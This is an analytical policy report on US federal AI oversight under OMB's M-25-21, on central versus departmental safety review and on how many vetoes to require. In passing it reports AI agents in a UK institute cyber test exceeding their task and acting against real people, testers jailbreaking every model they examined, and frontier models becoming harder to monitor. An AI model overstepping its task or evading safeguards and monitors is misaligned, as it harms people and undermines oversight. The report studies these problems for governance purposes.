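- Offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- Let users and the public give feedback, "where appropriate".

Four of the seven duties are worded so that the agency judges how far they go. OMB was stricter about the deadline, giving agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had the safeguards in place. They had to stop using any high-impact system that fell short.

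The impact assessment must include comments from an independent reviewer, who has no veto. The comments go to the person who signs to accept the risk. OMB wants agencies to place this responsibility at the "lowest appropriate level", and a footnote encourages them to choose an official who is accountable for the results of the work that the AI supports. This makes sense because that official will bear the consequences, but the same official also likely asked for the system.

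### Waivers and pilots

A CAIO may waive a safeguard for a particular system after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Safety grounds could justify a waiver for an emergency service that would otherwise have to return to a worse method while it finished its tests. The wording about operations is looser, because the agency decides what is unacceptable. However, the CAIO cannot delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

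Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the CAIO certifies them and keeps a central record. People who encounter the AI should be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency should apply the safeguards "where practicable". OMB set no maximum number of people or months, so a lenient CAIO could keep a risky system outside the rules for some time by continuing to call it a pilot. The lack of a limit matters because Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were in a pilot or had not yet reached deployment.

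### Promoting AI and checking it

Under the Trump administration, OMB wants CAIOs to "champion their agency's AI goals" while managing the risks. The Biden administration's M-24-10 had already given CAIOs both jobs.

A CAIO succeeds by getting AI adopted but also makes decisions that could hold adoption up. A delay annoys colleagues immediately, whereas harm may appear much later and fall on strangers, and no one outside the agency has to approve the decision. The worry is that this conflict of interest will lead a CAIO to let through some harmful systems that an official who didn't also have to promote AI would have stopped.

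The claim about power is secure, because the CAIO grants waivers, certifies pilots and can correct a doubtful risk label, or help a project along by leaving the label alone. It is less clear that CAIOs gain only from adoption. OMB's language certainly favors adoption, but M-25-21 does not determine how an agency head judges a CAIO's work, and a CAIO whose system wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits would probably not expect credit for launching it on time.

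The step about delay and harm is the most doubtful. Federal technologists interviewed by Brookings described a culture already averse to risk, where even talented staff might choose conventional approaches if they weren't sure their leaders would support an experiment. There, an official who promotes AI may correct a bias towards refusal. The argument is stronger in an agency whose leaders are impatient for results.

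OMB learns of a waiver only after the CAIO has granted it. The governance board is an internal check, and CAIOs must coordinate waivers with "other relevant officials", but this does not necessarily require their consent. Agencies can also write their own looser or tighter policies. The National Archives lets its CAIO grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. By contrast, a Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's CAIO waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

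One of those bans covers improper large-scale surveillance. In the same month, the department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency would check any AI used under the contract against the directive. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and has no expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so on paper the CAIO cannot use one to avoid complying with M-25-21. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects any competent CAIO to find a justification anyway.

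Defenders of the role reply that an official inside the agency knows its work and can act early. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) interviewed CAIOs for *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* and heard that internal appointees already understood their agency's systems, data and uses of AI, which had been critical in meeting deadlines, and could rely on existing relationships. An official who promotes AI may also hear about a project while it is still easy to change, because teams have more reason to bring their ideas to someone who can help than to someone who can only refuse.

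This is a good argument for an inside reviewer, but it doesn't show that the reviewer should also be the promoter. An agency could employ one person for each job, and both would know its work. Only the claim about hearing early favours combining the jobs. Researchers could test it by comparing agencies that split the jobs with agencies that don't, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Officials with a third job

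Wang and colleagues found 80 publicly named CAIOs in October 2024, and 71 of them (89%) held another post. Of those named, 29% were also chief information officers, so they might be promoting, buying and checking the same product. Only the Department of Justice had hired its CAIO from outside government.

Interviewees disagreed about whether this mattered. Some thought that a small agency did not have enough AI work for a full-time post. CAIOs at larger agencies said that the volume of work and questions from Congress and the media could strain someone with two roles. There was little money for extra help. About a third of agencies had asked Congress for AI funding for 2025. Their requests for CAIO offices averaged $270,000, excluding the Defense Department's request for $435 million. That average might pay for one or two experienced specialists. One interviewee thought that even the government-wide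 council of CAIOs knew too little about AI.

These findings weaken the defenders' reply more than they strengthen the conflict argument, because insiders can act early only if they have time to review projects and know enough to spot the problems.

### A reviewer who did not build the system

OMB has eased the conflict in one respect, because a CAIO who promotes a system no longer has to be its independent reviewer too. Under M-24-10, the CAIO or an agency advisory board independently evaluated risky systems, according to Langevin. M-25-21 allows anyone in the agency who was not involved in a system's development to evaluate it.

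But not having built a system makes a reviewer only weakly independent. The reviewer could work near the development team and report to the manager who commissioned the project. The old reviewers were senior enough to raise unwelcome objections, while a new one may be a junior analyst who is reluctant to do so. M-25-21 also does not require the reviewer to know how to test a model. In a small agency, the only people who know how may have built the system and so be disqualified.

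The memo gives the reviewer's comments some protection by requiring the agency to keep them in the assessment and show them to the person who signs. If that official ignores a clear warning, there will be a record, but the public and OMB may never see that record.

### The record of earlier mandates

Agencies had a poor record of following AI rules before chief AI officers existed. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a Stanford study, searched public sources in late 2022 for evidence that agencies had carried out the 45 requirements in two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. According to its abstract, the study could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of them.

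The detailed results are worse, and slightly inconsistent. The text lists 11 requirements as implemented, 7 as not implemented and 26 as impossible to confirm, which adds up to 44 rather than the stated 45. It also gives 11 out of 45 as "roughly 27 percent", which would fit 12 better, and two column headings in the summary table seem to be swapped. Most likely, the researchers could confirm that about a quarter of the requirements had been implemented. Agencies may have met some of the others without reporting it.

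Duties to publish something are easier to check. Only 5 of 41 agencies had posted a required plan on regulating AI, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan. Lawrence and colleagues also looked for inventories of AI uses at 220 agencies and found that 168 had neither published one nor appeared in their parent agency's. Some of these may have had no AI to list, but others were demonstrably using machine learning. Even on the count most favourable to the government, 47% of agencies had published no inventory. The researchers blamed vague instructions and a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership.

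M-24-10 produced a much better response. Wang and colleagues found that 30 of 35 large agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI, and 33 had publicly named a CAIO. Agencies also had a deadline and a template from OMB, so it is hard to tell how much the CAIO role contributed. Of 42 plans, 37 mentioned an AI governance body, but only 14 specified safeguards for generative AI and only 9 explained how those safeguards worked.

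### Four compliance plans

Agencies wrote new plans in the autumn of 2025 to comply with M-25-21, and Langevin compared four of them. Homeland Security had its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, and its waivers required a written risk assessment and a yearly re-evaluation. GSA had an AI safety team to examine possible high-impact uses, and anyone who wanted a waiver had to apply to both a senior board and the CAIO. GSA's process partly addresses the conflict of interest, because the official who promotes AI does not consider waiver requests alone.

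The Department of Labor did not expect to need waivers. According to FedScoop, it had a form for assessing each use and assigning it a risk category, and it kept the assessments in a "secure repository". Outsiders therefore cannot judge how thorough they are. The small Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency did not expect to need waivers either, and had not finished its procedure for them. It works in criminal justice, where a bad risk score could do a lot of damage, and it had less capacity than the others to detect one.

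Langevin concludes that protection will vary with an agency's resources rather than with the danger of what it does. That is probably true of small agencies, but events in April 2026 suggest that money and a well-developed plan are not enough to ensure protection.

### Which systems count as high-impact

OMB published the combined inventory for 2025 in April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, 105% more than in 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings puts the increase at 69% because it starts from a higher total for 2024. Some of the growth only reflects better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it included research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed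 government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Agencies labelled 445 uses (12.3%) as high-impact. Another 110 belonged to a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but agencies decided they were exceptions. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of the matched uses that carried the stricter label in 2024, agencies kept it on 175 and removed it from 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. The 32 included systems that help FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

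Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, thought it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, because AI usually informs a person's decision, and its exact weight is hard to measure. She suggested it would be easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be clearer, but it would also cover many trivial uses, and an agency that had to write an impact assessment for every case-file summary would soon write them badly. Langevin finds that M-24-10's definitions already used the phrase "principal basis".

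Agencies have a strong incentive to use the phrase, because removing the high-impact label exempts a system from all seven safeguards and an official less senior than the CAIO can do it. A waiver exempts a system only from particular safeguards, and the CAIO must personally decide on it and the agency must report it to OMB within 30 days. If an agency removes the label from a use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, it must publish a reason, but OMB sees the full explanation only if it asks. A small number of waivers is therefore poor evidence that agencies are meeting the safeguards.

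### The deadline of 3 April 2026

There is no official count of how many of the 445 high-impact uses met the deadline. The best account is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies and checked their inventories.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage |
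| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and reported that it had all the safeguards |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with its independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from one use; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Removed the label from two uses; reported one waiver |
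| GSA | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had published no update |

The American design has worked best at Veterans Affairs. The department has more high-impact uses than all the other agencies combined, including some in breast and bowel examinations, and it reported on every one it had deployed. The deadline also made agencies withdraw some uses. Veterans Affairs and the State Department alone ended five high-impact uses or moved them back a stage, and Labor had paused or discontinued whatever did not meet the standards. A rule with a deadline can evidently stop some systems without a central team examining each one.

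The other results are less encouraging. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory showed that monitoring and review were still in development. Homeland Security, whose compliance plan was among the more developed, published nothing by the deadline. It was then using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing their faces. A partial government shutdown had disrupted the department for more than 50 days, but it had known the deadline for a year.

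Energy's only waiver excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, though the tool did not need a waiver because the department had not classed it as high-impact. Microsoft's Copilot assistant and the program for building custom versions of it lost the high-impact label. This may well have been correct, because an assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for any decision about a citizen. But it becomes one if a caseworker starts using it to rank letters, and without the label the department will not have to apply the safeguards.

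M-25-21 has no extension procedure like the one in M-24-10, so agencies that were running late could not get an extension. That month, Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A blank entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing, and some agencies filled in their entries around the deadline. Even so, OMB could not have used the inventory to tell which systems agencies had to turn off.

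### After the deadline

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has not filled this gap. It has reviewed AI requirements, purchases and privacy, but has not audited whether the safeguards for high-impact AI exist and work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which came out before the deadline, counted 94 AI-related requirements on agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, urged agencies to collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases. A GAO review of privacy found that, as of January 2026, OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten challenges that experts had identified.

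M-25-21 seems to have remained the governing memo. In spring 2026 OMB issued another memo encouraging agencies to buy commercial products. In September President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the legal definitions stayed the same for the time being.

Central bodies have also advised agencies on how to read the rules. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. OMB's list presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. An agency that follows the August advice can use more AI in hiring with fewer safeguards,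 and a CAIO would need some confidence to insist on the stricter reading.

Staff cuts have made the safeguards harder to meet even for agencies that accept them, according to an IT official at the Department of Agriculture in October (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If the department can no longer provide suitable human oversight of a high-impact system, M-25-21 requires it to stop using the system or obtain a waiver from its CAIO.

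## Whether a central team reviews safety better

An agency with too few people to oversee its AI could ask a central team to review it. How well that worked would depend on how much of the review the team took on, because testing a model, judging a particular use of it, and monitoring it after launch require different information, which different parts of government hold.

### What each task needs

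Testing a model means finding out what it can do and how easily people can get around its safeguards, regardless of how a department plans to use it. Testers need close access to the model, a lot of computing power and specialists in subjects such as hacking and biology. AI developers have most of these and a few government institutes have some, but a department that wants to use a model to sort letters has almost none.

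To judge a use, a reviewer has to ask who could be harmed if this model did this job. For the letter-sorting tool, that requires knowing what the letters look like, which ones are urgent, what the people who write them are legally entitled to, and what caseworkers do when letters pile up. The department's own lawyers, policy officials and caseworkers know these things. The review also needs someone who knows enough statistics to compare the tool's rankings with those of experienced staff, but a department can borrow a statistician more easily than a central team can gain years of casework experience.

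Monitoring a system after launch requires information about its results, such as complaints, successful appeals and urgent letters that the tool had ranked low. Departments, suppliers and tribunals hold this information, but nobody yet has a settled method for using it. The US government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), held three workshops on post-launch monitoring in 2025 and reviewed the literature. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, reported repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring (NIST, 2026).

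### The case for pooling reviewers

Supporters of a central team rely on five claims:

- Expertise in AI safety is scarce.
- Pooling it raises the quality of review.
- People outside a project judge it more independently than the people who want it.
- One team can see patterns across departments.
- If many departments use the same model, the government needs to test it only once.

The National Audit Office has reported persistent gaps in government's specialist skills, and an imbalance between large technology suppliers and the officials who deal with them. Senior leaders who are not specialists usually make the decisions about funding, scope and procurement. If twenty departments each try to hire a good model tester, most of them will probably fail. But a central team would be short of people who understand disability benefits or asylum law. These shortages are a reason to pool model specialists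 in a central team while keeping experts in each department's work where they are.

The best evidence that pooling raises quality comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 of the most advanced AI models. The tests covered cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). The testers found a way around the safeguards of every model. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A department that plans to offer the public a chatbot could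 hardly have discovered for itself that a model's own safeguards are not enough, but it can use that finding.

The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), does similar work. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it evaluate models before release, and it renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It has also assessed Chinese models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

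None of these tests would reveal whether a letter-sorting tool gives low priority to letters from people who write in poor English. A central team that tried to check for such problems in every department would have a large caseload, since US agencies alone listed 445 high-impact uses for 2025. A small team would probably end up reading departments' forms instead of testing the systems itself. That could be worse than no review if departments took the team's signature as proof that somebody had tested the system.

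Pooling safety reviews in one team also means that a small budget or a setback there affects every department that relies on it. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

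### Independent of whom?

A central reviewer did not design the department's project and will not get credit for launching it. This is an advantage over the US arrangement, in which a chief AI officer both promotes AI and checks it. But a central team works for ministers or a president, who may want rapid adoption more than any department does.

CAISSI is one example. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three of the centre's leaders to the White House, and a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department were one reason. Two former officials said in November that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices, ABC News reported. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after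 a few months. Critics fear that officials could now soften or bury findings to suit the technology industry, while others hope that being close to the president will bring the centre influence and money.

Nobody has shown that anyone changed a result, but the ABC News report said the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST does list new draft guidance and an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. Agencies mostly buy American models, so they lose much of the centre's benefit if it doesn't publish findings on those. Besides assessing models, CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government, and one of its jobs is to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

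The UK has a milder version of the same problem. In the July 2026 reorganisation, the Cabinet Office took over the AI Security Institute from the science department, along with the job of getting the public sector to adopt AI. A safety team there would be independent of the letter-sorting project, but its department would want such projects to succeed.

Private firms could review safety instead. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which it called nascent, but firms that check other organisations' systems made up a fairly small part of it. Private reviewers would be independent of ministers but would have a reason to please the department paying them.

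### Seeing patterns and testing once

A central team could notice that two departments had made the same mistake, a pattern neither department would see alone. The National Audit Office expects some AI pilots to fail and wants a way to share the lessons from each one. But a central team can only find patterns in what departments report to it, and the centre of the UK government has no full list of the AI in use. This advantage therefore comes from requiring departments to report, which a government could do without making them wait for permission.

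Testing a shared model once saves effort. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA evaluate the models on its USAi platform, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The two bodies also planned guidelines for assessments before launch and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards, in line with their "distinct missions and operations", so they did not treat one central test as sufficient. A model that summarises research papers well may still summarise medical evidence for a benefit claim badly.

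Models also change after approval. A supplier can replace the model behind a product, or a department can connect it to new data. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in the UK institute's own tests that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If a central team approves a system on the understanding that monitoring will catch bad behaviour, that approval may not be sound for the next version. A one-off approval should at least name the version and lapse when the supplier replaces it. This is hard to apply to AI inside ordinary office software, where a department may not know that anything has changed. If the central team's single test misses a fault, the fault reaches every department that relies on that test.

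### Robodebt: the power to refuse, without the facts

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation, not advanced AI, to recover overpaid benefits. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people whom a Royal Commission had referred to it, explains how the scheme worked. The Department of Human Services averaged a person's annual earnings from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported earning each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that the earnings they had reported were right or repay the difference in benefit.

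Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half while truthfully reporting no earnings. The calculation assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, so the person appears to have hidden income in all 13 fortnights on benefits. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found the method inaccurate and unlawful. The government counts more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

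Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme started. In November 2014 David Mason of the Department of Social Services, which was not the department proposing the scheme, wrote that averaging did "not accord with legislation", because the law required fortnightly assessment. A colleague told Human Services in January 2015 that Social Services did not support the plan, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Legal advice from November 2014 also went against averaging, but the Royal Commission found no evidence that it reached Human Services at the time, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

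Australia already had a central reviewer with full power to refuse Robodebt. The Expenditure Review Committee, the part of Cabinet that decides on spending, approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. It had received 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, and the one containing Robodebt mentioned neither averaging nor the legal objection. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found, on the balance of probabilities, that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the proposal was being prepared.

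A central safety team that read the same proposal would probably have approved it too. It would have done better by insisting on a test of the calculation on a few hundred old cases where officials already knew the right answer, since the cases of people with irregular work would have exposed the fault. That test required arithmetic and access to files, but no knowledge of AI.

Independent review got a second chance in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry after heavy public criticism. An in-house lawyer had just called the arguments for averaging "weak" and urged the department to get outside advice, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). Officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but said the scheme had changed since then, which the Royal Commission found to be false. They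 withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that it had not changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme continued.

This weakens the claim that outsiders review better, because the Ombudsman was about as far outside the project as a public body can be, but it lacked one set of documents. Independence would be of little use to any central AI team without the right to see original documents and question the junior staff who wrote them.

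While the scheme was running, tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes. The scheme still continued until the Solicitor-General's advice and a Federal Court ruling in late 2019. A central team that collected tribunal decisions and could order a system to stop might have ended it years earlier. That would have taken courage, because the team would have answered to ministers who wanted the savings. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commissioner wrote that she was struck by how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

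### The fraud model at Work and Pensions

The UK case is less severe, and it is harder to say what a good reviewer should have done. People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their costs until the first payment. In 2021–22, the Department for Work and Pensions began using a machine-learning model to flag requests that might be fraudulent, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. A member of staff then decides whether to pay, without knowing that the model flagged the request.

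The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, compares groups by how often the model flagged their requests in 2024–25 and how often staff then refused the flagged requests. Each figure below is a ratio, and the baseline is people aged 35 to 44 for age and UK nationals for nationality.

| Group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that staff refused a flagged request |
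|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The very large figure for the oldest group is based on about 0.1% of the cases, so it is weak evidence. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying. Multiplying them gives about 1.6, so requests from this group were refused after a flag about 1.6 times as often as requests from the baseline group, although the model flagged them 2.8 times as often. Many of the extra flags were on people whom staff then cleared. Flags on non-UK nationals were about as accurate as flags on UK nationals but more than twice as common, and whether that is fair depends partly on the reviewer's definition of fairness.

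An outside statistician might also have challenged how the assessment measures accuracy. The department counts a flag as correct whenever staff refuse the advance, so wrongly refusing an honest person makes the model look more accurate.

The department knew about the disparities well before it published these figures. UKAuthority reported that it was checking fairness weekly because of some evidence of bias against older claimants. An earlier internal analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the public learned of this analysis only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law. The department said it had no immediate concerns. After Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised it, the department promised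 to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

A central reviewer relying on the public register would have learned very little. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* entry appeared in December 2025, about four years after the model came into use, and the department withheld 17 of the entry's fields, including how it collected the training data and how complete the data were. The Independent Monitoring Authority (2026), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, learned more through an inspection. Its staff visited the department, examined classified information and were satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor, but the authority could not publish the details. Its finding does not explain away the disparity,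 because a model can flag one group more often by using other information correlated with nationality.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the 2025 assessment because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the department's optional equality questions. A central team could have told the department to collect better data, but no reviewer could have tested for racial bias with the data available.

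A reviewer would also have wanted to know what the model achieved. The department justified keeping it partly by saying that it was about three times better than random selection at finding fraud and had helped to more than halve the estimated scale of the problem. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's permanent secretary, later put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. The department has no programme of random checks to measure the amount of advances fraud, so the model's wider effect is difficult to establish.

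Even so, a sensible central reviewer might well have let the model run. Before it was introduced, every claimant had to attend an appointment before getting an advance, and honest claimants flagged by the model typically wait one extra day. The reviewer could have required the department to retrain the model sooner, publish the disparities and check a sample of refusals for mistakes. The department decided in 2025 to retrain it. No central body had the power to require these measures on safety grounds, so the pressure came from campaigners and Parliament.

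### How the centre does on each task

There is a strong case for having a central team test models. Few people have the skills, developers will give only a few outsiders access to their unreleased models, and most of the results apply wherever a department uses the model. But of all the review tasks, testing models would have helped the people in both of these cases least. The AI Security Institute could have examined Robodebt's calculation at length and found no dangerous capability, because the danger came from applying it to people with irregular earnings.

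A central team is probably worse at judging whether a use of AI is safe than a good department, but better than a department that would rather not find problems. The most accurate early review of Robodebt came from officials in another department who understood benefits law and had not designed the scheme. A government could copy that by choosing a reviewer who knows the field but doesn't work on the project, giving them access to the files, and lending them a specialist from the central team. Whether the reviewer should also be able to refuse permission is a separate question, because a second veto prevents some mistakes and creates others.

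Departments have to do most of the monitoring after launch, because they handle the cases and receive the complaints. A central team can still provide someone outside the department whose job is to notice when tribunals repeatedly rule against a system, or when it repeatedly flags the wrong people, and to demand an answer. Neither Australia nor the UK had anyone in that role.

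## One approval or two: how the order of reviewers changes the mistakes

Giving a central team a veto on top of a department's own review means fewer harmful systems get through (false approvals), but more beneficial ones are blocked (false refusals). The value of the veto depends on how many mistakes of each kind there are and how much harm they do.

The standard model of this trade-off comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), which compares bureaucratic economies with markets. It defines a hierarchy as a system in which every reviewer must approve a project, and a polyarchy as one in which any single reviewer can. A central gate on top of a departmental board is a hierarchy. Governments also have something like polyarchy, because one department can try a product that another has refused. A central team that replaced the departmental board would be neither,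 since there would still be only one reviewer.

### The arithmetic of a second veto

Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each approves a certain kind of proposal with probability p. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved, so the overall chance of approval is p². In a polyarchy, the first reviewer approves with probability p, and the second can still approve what the first refuses, which adds (1 − p)p. The overall chance is then p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p).

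Unless p is 0 or 1, p² is smaller than p, and p(2 − p) is larger. This is true for both good and harmful proposals, so under either rule, adding a second reviewer of the same ability reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

Suppose there are 100 proposals for AI systems, 90 good and 10 harmful. Each reviewer approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the harmful ones. The last three columns below show the net value of the approved systems when each good one adds 1 and each harmful one subtracts 2, 9 or 25.

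| Arrangement | Good systems approved | Harmful systems approved | Net value, harm = 2 | Net value, harm = 9 | Net value, harm = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72 | 2 | 68 | 54 | 22 |
| Two, both must agree | 57.6 | 0.4 | 56.8 | 54 | 47.6 |
| Two, either may approve | 86.4 | 3.6 | 79.2 | 54 | −3.6 |

The second reviewer blocks 1.6 harmful systems and 14.4 good ones. Nine out of ten of these refusals are mistakes, even though the reviewer judges 80% of harmful systems and 80% of good ones correctly. This is because harmful proposals were scarce to begin with, and the first reviewer has already removed most of them.

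The veto is worthwhile only if a harmful system does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. In general, let s be the share of proposals that are good, and let a and b be the chances that a reviewer approves a good one and a harmful one. The break-even ratio of harm to benefit is s × a(1 − a) divided by (1 − s) × b(1 − b). The term a(1 − a) is the chance that the first reviewer approves a good proposal and the second refuses it. When a is 80% and b is 20%, a(1 − a) and b(1 − b) are both 0.16 and cancel out, leaving 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. The ratio would be 99 if only one proposal in a hundred were harmful, and 1 if half were.

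For a meeting summariser, the ratio of harm to benefit is probably well below nine. Suppose a good one saves a department £100,000 a year in staff time. A bad one, which sometimes records the wrong decision, would have to do more than £900,000 of damage to justify giving a second reviewer a veto. That much damage is unlikely, because someone who was at the meeting will usually notice the error. If the damage were £200,000, the department would do better with one reviewer, and better still if a second reviewer could overrule the first one's refusal.

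A system that decides who is eligible for benefits could easily be on the other side of the line. If a good one saves £1 million and a harmful one wrongly stops payments of £500 to 50,000 people, the harm is £25 million before the cost of correcting the errors. At that ratio, two vetoes are worth more than twice as much as one. These figures are invented, and a real government would have to guess most of them, including the share of proposals that are harmful, but its guesses only need to be accurate enough to show which side of the line a system is on.

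### What to do with a split verdict

Sah and Stiglitz explain the same result another way. If both reviewers look at every proposal, the two arrangements give different answers only when the reviewers disagree. Under a central veto, any disagreement means refusal. In the example, the reviewers disagree about 28.8 good proposals and 3.2 harmful ones.

Competent reviewers often disagree, so the second reviewer may refuse without having spotted a real problem, which makes this policy less prudent than it seems. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) reports that about half of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other. That figure doesn't carry over directly to safety reviews, because a conference has limited places and a safety review doesn't.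 Still, a single refusal is weaker evidence of danger than it seems to the person who has to act on it.

The example also assumes that reviewers keep the same standards whatever the arrangement. In the second half of their analysis, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be. Those in a hierarchy sensibly set a lower standard, because each knows that the other will look too. Reviewers in a polyarchy set a higher one, because nobody will recheck their approvals and some of the proposals they receive have already been refused elsewhere. With fixed standards, a worse set of proposals favours the hierarchy, but this can reverse when reviewers adjust their standards. In one case they solved, where a bad project lost as much as a good one gained, the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half the projects were good.

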